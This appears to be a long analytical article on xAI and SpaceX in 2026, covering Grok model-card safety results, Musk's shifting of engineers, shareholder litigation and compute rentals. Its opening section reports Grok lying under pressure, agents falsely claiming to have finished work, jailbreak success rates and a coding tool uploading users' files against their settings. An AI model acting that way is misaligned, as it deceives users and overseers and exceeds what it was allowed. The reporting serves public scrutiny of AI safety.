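xAI released Grok 4.5 without a model card, as Handy AI noted the next day. It had done the same with Grok 4 a year earlier, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, criticised the lack of safety documents too, though the byline suggests that an AI system wrote the article.

The Grok 4.5 model card came out on 14 July, six days after the release, so customers had used the model for most of a week before they could read how often it helped with dangerous requests. The Grok 4.6 card is dated the day of that model's release, and xAI corrected several of its results five days later, including those for hacking, self-harm and honesty. Grok 4.7 also has a card.

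The two summer cards cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, attempts to bypass safeguards, self-harm and honesty. Lower figures are better throughout this table.

| What xAI measured | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Helped with harmful requests | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Helped after a standard jailbreak | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Helped on StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests | 1.5% | 3.9% |
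| Helped with harmful or risky hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Failed to respond properly to a user at risk of self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Lied under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Made unsupported factual claims | 0.98% | 1.7% |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. Grok 4.6 resisted xAI's own collection of jailbreaks much better than Grok 4.5 did, but it did worse on the StrongREJECT benchmark. xAI may have patched the attacks it already knew about, which doesn't always protect a model against others. The failure rates are all low, but a model that answers millions of requests will still fail many times.

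Both versions of Grok complied with the hacking requests far less often than Opus 4.8 (22.8 per cent) or GPT-5.6 Sol (35.7 per cent). xAI designed the test, and the result depends heavily on which requests it counted as harmful.

Without safeguards, Grok 4.5 correctly answered 65.5 per cent of the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work with viruses, and Grok 4.6 answered 67.4 per cent. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent when the test's designers gave it to them. xAI wrote that both models were below its safety thresholds and would be of limited help to people who were already trained, but neither model card gives the threshold. Answering questions is easier than growing a virus, so xAI may be right about the risk, but readers can't check how close the models came to the threshold.

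The Grok 4.6 card, from August, omits some tests that xAI reported for Grok 4.5 in July. Grok 4.5 had shown political or other bias in 20.4 per cent of cases, a rate xAI called "contained", but the new card has no bias result. xAI also left out its test of whether the model falsely claims to have finished work, which is one of the more useful things to measure in an agent that works alone for hours. Grok 4.5's reports had been completely true 84 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for Opus 4.8, but about one in six still contained something false.

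The April card, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), treated loss of control as one of two main kinds of risk. Neither summer card has a section on it, although xAI was making Grok more independent. The summer cards still include some related tests under "Behaviors", such as those for lying under pressure, but no tests of whether Grok would resist being shut down or hide its actions from the people supervising it.

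Some outsiders tested Grok 4.6. xAI gave unnamed evaluators an unrestricted version and wrote that the evaluators confirmed its own findings on hacking. The biology software company LatchBio examined how the model handled dangerous biological work. According to SpaceXAI, Grok often detected when a user's stated purpose didn't match the files it had been given, and then refused. This is encouraging, but it is the developer's summary of LatchBio's tests.

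The most serious problem an outsider found that summer was in Grok Build, the coding tool that ran Grok 4.5. On 14 July, the date of the model card, the researcher Tinh Dang reported that the tool was uploading users' entire code repositories to xAI's cloud storage, including passwords and files users had told it not to open. This happened even when users had turned off the setting that let xAI use their data to improve its models. xAI stopped the uploads the same day, Musk promised to delete the data, and two days later the company published Grok Build's source code.

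## Has Musk moved engineers between his projects before, and who bears the cost?

Musk has used engineers from one of his companies to help another since at least 2022, when he brought more than 50 Tesla employees into Twitter. Tesla and Twitter had different owners, so Tesla's shareholders could complain that they were paying to repair someone else's business. Starlink and Grok have had the same owners since February 2026, so SpaceX's shareholders bear any harm to Starlink but also get any benefit to Grok.

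### Tesla engineers at Twitter

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. The next day, *Musk is using his Tesla tech chiefs to help him inspect Twitter* (Hetzner, 2022) reported that Tesla software engineers were involved in the inspection and that this might be a misuse of Tesla's assets. Tesla had public shareholders, while Twitter now belonged to Musk and a group of private investors.

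Internal documents showed that more than 50 Tesla employees had permission to work at Twitter, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk enlists more than 50 Tesla workers* (2022), which relayed CNBC's reporting. Most were software engineers from Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. Two people came from the Boring Company, Musk's tunnelling business, and one from Neuralink, which develops brain implants.

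Some of the Tesla employees Musk moved were very senior. In *Elon Musk has pulled more than 50 Tesla employees*, Kolodny (2022) named Ashok Elluswamy, a director of software development, and Milan Kovac, who directed engineering for Autopilot and Tesla's humanoid robot. It wasn't clear how they would divide their time. When Tesla employees help Musk's other companies, those companies can pay them as consultants, but that doesn't compensate Tesla for the work the employees would otherwise have done.

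Musk testified in a Delaware court that November that the engineers had volunteered to help after hours. If so, Tesla lost little except some of their energy, although a request from the chief executive is hard to refuse. The episode looks a lot like the June announcement, with dozens of people, many of them senior programmers, giving part of their time to a product outside their field.

### Chips meant for Tesla

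In December 2023 Musk had Nvidia send X 12,000 H100 chips that were meant for Tesla. In exchange, Tesla was to receive chips from X's later orders. At $30,000 each, a typical price at the time, the chips were worth about $360 million.

When the chip swap became public in June 2024, Musk said that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. If that was true, Tesla lost nothing by waiting, but its shareholders had to rely on the word of a man who also controlled X. The swap was easier to reverse than a transfer of engineers, because H100s are interchangeable and a company can't get back the months its best programmer spent elsewhere.

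### The shareholder suit over xAI

On 13 June 2024, a pension fund for bakers and truck drivers in Cleveland and two other Tesla shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's directors. They called it "preposterous" that a chief executive could start a competing company and then divert talent and resources to it (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says*, 2024). They alleged that at least 11 Tesla employees had left for xAI (National Technology News, *Musk faces Tesla shareholder lawsuit over alleged AI company diversion*).

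It was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue a company's leaders on the company's behalf. Any damages normally go to the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Last Dance in Delaware Court Consolidated by Chief Judge*, so the pension fund would benefit only through its Tesla shares.

Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Tesla’s Texas Forum Bylaw* lists the claims in this and two related suits, which include misappropriating assets and usurping a corporate opportunity. A corporate opportunity is a business chance that a director or officer should have left to the company. Delaware courts ask whether the company could afford the opportunity, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had some claim to it, and whether taking it put the person in conflict with his duties. Tesla had plenty of money and develops self-driving software and robots,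 so the shareholders had a serious argument on at least the first two points.

The 11 employees are a weaker part of the case. Musk had said that one Tesla engineer was about to join OpenAI, so the choice was between OpenAI and xAI. If that was also true of the others, Tesla would have lost them anyway.

In April 2025 Musk and the other directors asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, calling it "a laundry list of disagreements" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors*, 2025). A lawyer for the directors warned that the court could become "a corporate nanny" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Tesla Move Sparks Delaware Debate on Lawsuit Jurisdiction*).

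The court never decided who was right. A few hours after the pension fund sued, Tesla's shareholders approved moving the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects Race to the Courthouse* (2026). The move came with a bylaw that sends derivative suits to Texas courts. On 13 April 2026 Vice Chancellor Bonnie David enforced that bylaw and dismissed all three suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026). She had taken over the litigation less than two weeks earlier, after Musk accused the previous judge of bias.

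The shareholders appealed to Delaware's supreme court on 13 May, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026) reported. Later coverage hasn't mentioned a ruling.

If the appeal fails, the shareholders may struggle to sue. Texas lets companies restrict derivative suits to investors who own at least 3 per cent of the shares. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) concluded that at Tesla only Musk qualifies. The article overlooks large index fund managers, though they rarely bring such suits. Lawyers also disagree on whether the restriction would apply to a case that began before it existed.

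### Why the merger changed the legal question

Directors have a fiduciary duty to act for their own company and its shareholders. Courts usually leave ordinary management decisions alone, even bad ones. They have traditionally been stricter when a controlling shareholder stands on both sides of a deal, because he can gain from terms that hurt the other shareholders.

Suppose Musk owns 15 per cent of Tesla and 42 per cent of SpaceX, and Tesla gives SpaceX $10 million worth of engineering for free. Musk loses $1.5 million through his Tesla shares and gains $4.2 million through his SpaceX shares, a net gain of $2.7 million. Tesla's other shareholders lose $8.5 million, minus whatever they gain through any SpaceX shares they own.

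If Starlink lends the same engineering to Grok, and the work is worth as much there, Musk gains back the $4.2 million he loses and every other SpaceX shareholder also breaks even. If the work is worth less to Grok, Musk has made a poor management decision, but he has not enriched himself at the other shareholders' expense.

A company that lends staff to a separately owned one can deal with the conflict of interest by charging a fair price and having independent directors approve it. The price is hard to set. An engineer who costs $400,000 a year costs about $46,000 for six weeks, but the lender could lose far more if the engineer's absence delays a product by a month.

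The older problem remains for Tesla engineers who help with Grok. Some came to xAI with people from SpaceX around March 2026, and press accounts don't make clear whether xAI paid Tesla for their time. The question will come up again if Tesla and SpaceX go ahead with Terafab, a planned chip factory. The two companies have a framework agreement for the project, but Tesla isn't obliged to stay in it.

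Moving people inside SpaceX can also make its accounts less clear. If Starlink keeps paying an engineer who works on Grok, Starlink looks less profitable and the AI division less expensive than they are. The sums are small, though. Even 99 engineers at $400,000 each would cost about $40 million a year, or 0.6 per cent of Starlink's operating profit at its mid-2026 rate.

### What SpaceX told investors about staff and control

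SpaceX described the problem fairly to investors before they bought shares. In its June prospectus, it said a tight labour market had already made it harder to recruit engineers, "particularly with respect to our AI segment", and warned that continued turnover could hurt morale as the company expanded its AI business. It also said that new technical staff take a lot of time and money to train, and that some had left for competitors before SpaceX got much benefit from them. SpaceX warned that losing "any significant number" of its existing engineers could seriously damage the company.

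That warning was about engineers leaving SpaceX, but a Starlink team also loses an engineer who moves to Grok. Some of SpaceX's government work requires programmers with national security clearances, who are harder to replace than those without.

Musk's own time is also divided. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) noted that many of the more unusual warnings in SpaceX's prospectus were about him. The company acknowledged that he "does not devote his full time and attention" to it because he also runs Tesla and is involved in Neuralink and the Boring Company (Electrek, 2026). But it also described itself as "highly dependent" on him (quoted in Moneywise).

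Shareholders who would rather keep the engineers on Starlink can do very little about it. Musk's Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares sold to the public carry one. PolicyRisk, a website that collects company filings, quotes a version of the prospectus that gives him 82.4 per cent of the votes, and other estimates go up to 85 per cent. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board, so Musk effectively chooses most of the directors who oversee him.

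*Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argued that his fans should worry about control this secure because Musk, then 54, might not be a good leader at 74 or 84. Investors knew about his control when they bought shares, and many presumably bought them because he would be in charge, but that only benefits them if his judgement about Grok is as good as his judgement about rockets.

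A lawsuit would also be difficult. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and if it adopted the full 3 per cent ownership threshold that state law allows, a shareholder would need about 390 million shares, worth $53 billion at the offer price, to bring a derivative suit. Selling is the only practical response for most shareholders who dislike the decision.

### Starlink and Starship since June

SpaceX's August results show no measurable harm to Starlink. On its earnings call, SpaceX (2026) reported that the service added a record 1.7 million-plus subscribers in the second quarter, up from 1.4 million in the first. Average revenue per subscriber stayed at $66 a month. Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion, blowing past Wall Street expectations* (2026) reports that Starlink's operating margin was 38.6 per cent, above the 35.9 per cent analysts had expected.

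These figures are weak evidence about the effect of moving the engineers because the quarter ended on 30 June, two days after Musk's post. They do cover almost three months in which Michael Nicolls and Matt Monson, two of Starlink's leaders, were also working at xAI. But people subscribe because of satellites, dishes and software that engineers finished long before, so customers might not notice for months even if Starlink's best programmers all left.

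Launches were also going well. SpaceX had made 78 in the first half of the year, or three a week, and its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in August that its Falcon rockets were flying more often than ever. Starship V3, the rocket's third version, had made two successful flights in the previous 90 days. Musk called the heat shield arguably Starship's biggest problem and considered it solved. He, Shotwell and the finance chief, Bret Johnsen, didn't mention any delay caused by lending engineers to AI, but managers rarely volunteer such information to investors.

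Schedules are a better place to look for harm than subscriber numbers, because a missing engineer affects unfinished work first. Musk and Shotwell gave these dates on the call:

| Milestone | Expected in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Starship's 14th flight, carrying the first V3 Starlink satellites for regular service | End of August 2026 |
| First attempts to catch both stages of Starship V3 | By the end of 2026 |
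| About 1,000 V3 satellites in orbit, enough to improve the service | Around the second quarter of 2027 |
| First launch of the next mobile phone satellites | 2027 |
| Starship docks with NASA's Orion spacecraft | 2027 |
| Starship lands astronauts on the Moon | 2028 |

A missed Starship date wouldn't be enough to show that moving engineers to Grok caused the delay. Starship was behind schedule long before SpaceX bought xAI, and a flight can slip because of a regulator, a bad valve or the weather. It would be stronger evidence if SpaceX's engineers were waiting for software whose developers had moved to AI work, but outsiders can't check that without the names of the reassigned engineers.

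The reassignment could also hurt people who own no SpaceX shares. NASA needs Starship for its Moon landing. Starlink's customers would have to wait longer for faster service, and the engineers who stayed behind would have more work.

### Are a few dozen engineers too many to lose?

Critics can point out that SpaceX took scarce senior people from its best business. Starlink was the only profitable part of the company in the second quarter, with $1.7 billion in operating income, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Starlink was also preparing its most important upgrade, the V3 satellite. Each one is supposed to provide about ten times the capacity of the current model, and Musk expects them to increase revenue rapidly.

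On the other hand, even 99 engineers are less than half a per cent of SpaceX's workforce, and many were working on AI only part-time. A company that launches three rockets a week should be able to cope with that.

But losing even a few people who were essential to V3 could be expensive. Starlink's operating income is about $570 million a month. If V3 eventually raises that by 10 per cent, each month of delay costs $57 million, more than the 99 engineers would cost in a year.

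Besides the engineers moved to Grok, at least 300 people are on rotation in the data centres. Together, the two groups could be nearly 2 per cent of the workforce and a much larger share of its experienced engineers.

SpaceX can afford to hire replacements. It had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, and it put $15.8 billion of the $18.4 billion it invested in the second quarter into AI computing. But new engineers need time to learn how Starlink works, so keeping the experienced ones on Grok through the V3 launches would be risky.

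## Is SpaceX still trying to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic?

SpaceX still competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly in coding tools and software agents, but it now earns much more from renting chips to other AI companies than from selling Grok. Since May 2026 it has agreed to rent much of its computing capacity to Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI. Grok uses SpaceX engineers and also chips that other companies are willing to pay a lot to rent.

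### The rental agreements

Anthropic was the first big customer. Krietzberg writes in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* that Musk had called the company "evil" less than three months before the deal. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI had struggled to combine with its newer sites, and part of Colossus 2. It agreed to pay nearly $45 billion over three years, or about $1.25 billion a month.

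The two companies kept enlarging the deal until October. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its own stock market listing in November, and IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting, gave the new terms. Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion by 2029. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026.

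Google and Reflection AI signed deals for SpaceX computing power in June. Google needed short-term capacity for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents, according to *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* (Popa, 2026). Reflection, which develops open-source AI, is paying SpaceX $6.3 billion, according to *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

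| Customer | Agreed | Capacity | Monthly payment | Total if it runs to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May, amended until October | Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus II | $1.25 billion at first, about $3.1 billion at full capacity | Up to $120.5 billion, by 2029 |
| Google | June | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, plus processors, memory and other parts | $920 million from October 2026 | About $30 billion, by June 2029 |
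| Reflection AI | June | Nvidia chips at Colossus | $150 million | $6.3 billion, or 42 months of payments |

Some reports put Google's payments at about $800 million a month, but the $920 million figure is probably more accurate because it comes from a securities filing.

The totals in the last column are much less certain than the monthly payments. Anthropic's minimum terms end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). The deals signed in the second quarter had a headline value of roughly $82 billion, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from them, probably because SpaceX left out the years in which its customers are free to cancel.

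For now, SpaceX seems to have no trouble finding customers for its computing capacity. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reported that it held talks with Microsoft over the summer and that Musk had been reluctant to enter the business. On 28 November Musk wrote that Google wanted to rent more. He had recently said that Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts, about four and a half times what SpaceX was running at the end of October, according to Faisal (2026), in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*. But Musk is the seller, and neither statement is a signed contract. SpaceX's forecasts include no future compute sales to OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Outlook Assumes No Future Compute Sales to OpenAI, Musk Says* (2026).

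### Did AI overtake the rest of SpaceX?

In August Musk told employees that by September AI would bring in more revenue than everything else SpaceX sold. "Not probably, definitely," he said, as quoted in The Next Web's *Musk says SpaceX AI will out-earn rockets by September*. AI had brought in $2.56 billion in the second quarter and the rest of the company $5.25 billion, so AI revenue had to more than double even if the rest didn't grow.

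It nearly tripled. Gerut (2026) reported the third-quarter results on 20 October in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. The table's split between rentals and other AI income is partly an estimate.

| Revenue, billions of dollars | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| – rentals | 1.6 | About 5.5 |
| – Grok, X, Cursor and other income | About 1.0 | About 2.1 |
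| Connectivity, mostly Starlink | 4.29 | 5.25 |
| Space | 0.96 | 1.77 |
| Total | 7.81 | 14.58 |

AI revenue exceeded Connectivity and Space revenue combined by $540 million over the quarter. If Musk meant only September, he was almost certainly still right, because AI revenue was growing quickly and September was the quarter's last month.

But he was right because of the rentals. Faisal estimated Anthropic's payments for the quarter at $5 billion. If Reflection paid its full rate for all three months, it added $450 million. Google wasn't due to start paying until October. That leaves about $2.1 billion for everything else in the AI division, less than a third of what Connectivity and Space earned.

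That $2.1 billion is still about twice the previous quarter's figure, but not all of the growth came from Grok. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, so the total includes Cursor's sales for the last seven weeks of the quarter. It also includes X's advertising, which brought in $1.84 billion in 2025, or about $460 million a quarter, and it may include revenue from smaller rental customers.

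Several reports in November misstated how much of SpaceX's revenue came from renting out compute. The summary of Udinmwen's article, for example, says SpaceX made more than half its revenue from renting compute to Anthropic and Google. The whole AI division brought in 52 per cent of revenue, while rentals brought in about 38 per cent by the estimate above.

The rentals also helped move SpaceX from an operating loss of $143 million in the second quarter to an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third. Excluding Connectivity, the company went from losing about $1.8 billion to making about $0.4 billion.

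Musk also predicted that AI would "significantly exceed" everything else in the fourth quarter. That looks likely, because Google's payments should add $2.76 billion. This would take AI revenue past $10 billion even if Anthropic paid no more than before, and Anthropic's bill is rising.

### What it costs to use a chip for Grok

SpaceX can't rent out the chips it keeps for Grok. It can estimate the lost rent from its contract with Google, which is paying $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs. That is roughly $8,400 a month for each GPU, including the processors and memory that go with it.

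At that price, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would earn about $840 million a month. Training a model on the whole cluster for 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation would cost SpaceX about $800 million in lost rent. At 10 per cent utilisation, training the same model would take 116 days and cost about $3.2 billion.

The rental business makes good engineers more valuable to Grok, which strengthens the case for borrowing them from Starlink. When xAI had more chips than it could use well, wasting them was embarrassing but didn't lose it a customer. Now a programmer who shortens a large training run by a week saves nearly $200 million in rental income.

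Grok 4.6 costs customers $6 per million output tokens, so a GPU answering users' questions would have to sell about 1.4 billion output tokens a month, or around 530 every second, to match the same $8,400 a month. Customers also pay for the text they send in, which lowers that target somewhat. A modern GPU can probably reach this speed by answering many people at once, so the harder part is finding enough paying customers.

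These sums hold only if somebody would rent the chips. Customers usually sign for tens of thousands at a time and want them for years, so SpaceX can't easily rent out a cluster for the three weeks between two experiments. Older chips are also worth less than new ones. And a good model could eventually earn far more than the rent, though nobody knows in advance which training run will produce it.

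### "Sell compute because we can't compete"

Musk told staff that the money each chip earned mattered more than benchmark scores, according to Faisal's account of the New York Times report. He also said that companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting them out.

In a group chat with hundreds of engineers from the AI division, Musk shared figures showing that the company was behind its competitors, and briefly renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". He warned that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was losing could be fired, and called such waste a betrayal of the team. He also made some engineers justify their use of expensive chips in the chat every week, according to IT之家.

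Musk renamed the chat in August, and Faisal dates the warning to August as well, though The New York Times published all this on 23 November and many headlines made it sound like news from that week. August was also when Grok came closest to its rivals on independent tests, and when Musk was telling employees that AI would soon earn more than the rest of the company. He could have meant both the warning and the promise, because the promised revenue came mostly from the companies he said SpaceX couldn't beat.

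The name may have been a taunt rather than a plan, since a chief executive who had given up on Grok would be unlikely to shame the people working on it. Still, Musk was complaining that the company was behind, and he repeated the complaint to staff in the autumn.

Some teams at xAI reportedly reran finished tests to look busy. Weekly reports are a reasonable response, because engineers will find it harder to rerun tests this way if they have to explain each large job to hundreds of colleagues.

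But the rule could also discourage useful research. Someone improving the chat service can show a saving within days, while someone testing a new way to train models may have nothing to show for months, and most such ideas fail. If both have to justify their chips against a rent of $8,400 a month, researchers may stick to small, safe improvements, which won't help a laboratory catch up with competitors who are making them too.

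### The Grok Imagine cuts

In November SpaceX laid off around 60 people, most of the team that worked on its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. A small team remains to maintain the product.

That is about 5 per cent of the workforce xAI had in the spring. It is also in the same range as the "dozens" of Starlink and Starship engineers Musk praised in June, so the AI division may have lost as many people in one week as it borrowed over several months. The two groups did different jobs, though, and a specialist in video models can't simply take over from a Starlink programmer who looks after a training cluster.

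Faisal wrote that SpaceX also ended its AI companions project in September and moved engineers from Digital Optimus, an AI tool for office work, to Grok's main features. Kitson (2026) wrote in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* that the project closed in September was a tutoring programme, and that the Imagine cuts also came in September. The Imagine date is probably wrong, because The Information called the division SpaceX Super Intelligence in its report, a name the division took only in October.

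Imagine was a large part of Grok's appeal to ordinary users. According to Krietzberg, the app's downloads peaked at 20 million in January, when Grok let people digitally undress others in photographs, and had fallen by more than half by May. He also cited a survey of 260,000 Americans in which 0.174 per cent paid for Grok and 6 per cent, about 34 times as many, paid for ChatGPT.

With numbers like these, it makes sense to put people and chips into products for businesses. SpaceX now has two main ones, Grok Build (formerly Cursor) and Grok Bot. Grok Bot, released in August, provides software agents that each have a cloud computer and sign in to apps to complete multi-step jobs. A company may pay hundreds of dollars a month for an agent that saves an employee's time, but few people would pay that much for a video generator.

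SpaceX's work on AI agents also puts it in direct competition with companies that rent its computing capacity. Google is renting SpaceX's chips to run its own business agents, and Anthropic sells Claude Code to the same programmers SpaceX hopes to reach with Grok Build.

### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX also depends on a rival for its coding tool, Cursor. Cursor had always let programmers choose among models from different developers, including OpenAI, which had worked with Cursor for nearly four years.

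On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed switching off the company's models in Cursor on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed. OpenAI also said it wouldn't supply Cursor with future models, which at the time meant Astra.

OpenAI's explanation was that it couldn't trust Musk's companies to keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk took over, and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. A coding tool is a good place to collect such outputs because the company running it can see the programmer's request, the model's answer, and often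 whether the code worked.

OpenAI may also have had other motives, since Musk had sued it and lost in May, and Cursor's new owner was selling a competing model. But the worry about distillation was reasonable, because Musk had admitted to it and xAI had just trained Grok 4.5 on data from Cursor.

OpenAI never cut off access to its models. It extended the November deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said that the agreement gives stronger protection against misuse of its models and their outputs, and that "important technical progress" by both companies had made it possible, but it didn't explain what that progress was. One possibility is a system that keeps OpenAI's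 answers out of Grok's training data and lets OpenAI verify that they stay out.

Both companies gain from this. OpenAI reaches more programmers, and SpaceX keeps customers who might have left a tool that lacked some of the best models. Those customers could have kept using OpenAI's models with their own accounts, but at standard prices and with more trouble. It is still a little awkward for SpaceX, which bought Cursor partly to reach programmers and then worked hard to keep selling them a competitor's models. Losing OpenAI's models would have mattered much less if Grok were clearly the best at coding.

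The deal makes Grok Build less dependent on Grok. Programmers can keep using the tool even when another model is better, and SpaceX can learn from how they work, within whatever limits OpenAI has set. But SpaceX has to persuade them to choose Grok from a menu that includes its strongest rivals.

### Landlord or competitor?

Some investors and analysts think SpaceX's future in AI is mostly in renting out GPUs, as companies known as neoclouds do. Tejas Dessai of the investment firm Global X told Krietzberg in May that "the race to model development might already be over" and that infrastructure still had plenty of room to grow. He described the focus on renting out GPUs as doubling down on what worked, not as a retreat.

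Financial figures since then have supported his view. Cathie Wood, an investor and longtime supporter of Musk, predicted that the Anthropic deal would bring in $5 to $6 billion or more a year. Anthropic's payments are now on course to reach about $37 billion a year. In November SpaceX also announced $74 billion of new data centres in Arizona and Texas, and sales of its AI products alone are far too low to justify that spending.

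Renting chips to Anthropic also helped a competitor that didn't have enough of them to meet demand for Claude. Anthropic had been raising prices and tightening usage limits, and it loosened those limits as soon as it announced the deal. Without SpaceX's chips, some frustrated programmers might have tried another coding tool. But in May few of them would have chosen Grok, which Musk himself had described as behind in coding, so the deal probably hurt OpenAI more than xAI.

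The other view is that SpaceX is still competing, but in fewer areas, and is using the rent to fund that work. It agreed to buy Cursor a month after it signed with Anthropic, which would have been a strange purchase for a company that was giving up on competing. It released three versions of Grok between July and September and is testing another. When it closed projects in the autumn, it moved some of their engineers to Grok's main features.

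SpaceX also seems to be keeping plenty of chips. If Anthropic and Reflection paid the same price per GPU as Google, Anthropic's full payments would cover about 370,000 chips and Reflection's about 18,000. Google rents another 110,000, which brings the total to roughly half a million. Musk has said that the company added more than a million AI chips after building the first Colossus, so it may have about half of them left. This is a crude estimate, and Anthropic may be renting more than 370,000 chips, because many of its chips are older and should be cheaper.

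The rent doesn't cover SpaceX's AI spending, though. At full rates, Anthropic, Google and Reflection will together pay about $12.5 billion a quarter. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI infrastructure in the third quarter, not counting wages, electricity and other costs of running Grok. Analysts expect its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029, up from about $51 billion in 2025, according to Gerut. If SpaceX has to borrow that much to build data centres, lenders will probably prefer them to be fully rented out under contract.

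On balance, SpaceX is still competing, but in fewer areas than Musk promised when he founded xAI. He has given up most of the work on video and companions, kept coding and agents, and rented rivals chips that his own teams couldn't use as profitably. People who call SpaceX a landlord are right that the money comes from renting out chips, but its staffing decisions fit better with a company that still wants to sell its own models.

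The 90-day notice periods make it risky to rely on either business alone. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of January, it could stop renting some of the capacity by the end of April, and SpaceX would lose its largest AI customer. If Grok were good, SpaceX could use the idle chips for it. SpaceX can also give notice and take chips back from Anthropic if it needs them to train or run Grok 5, at a known cost of several billion dollars a month.
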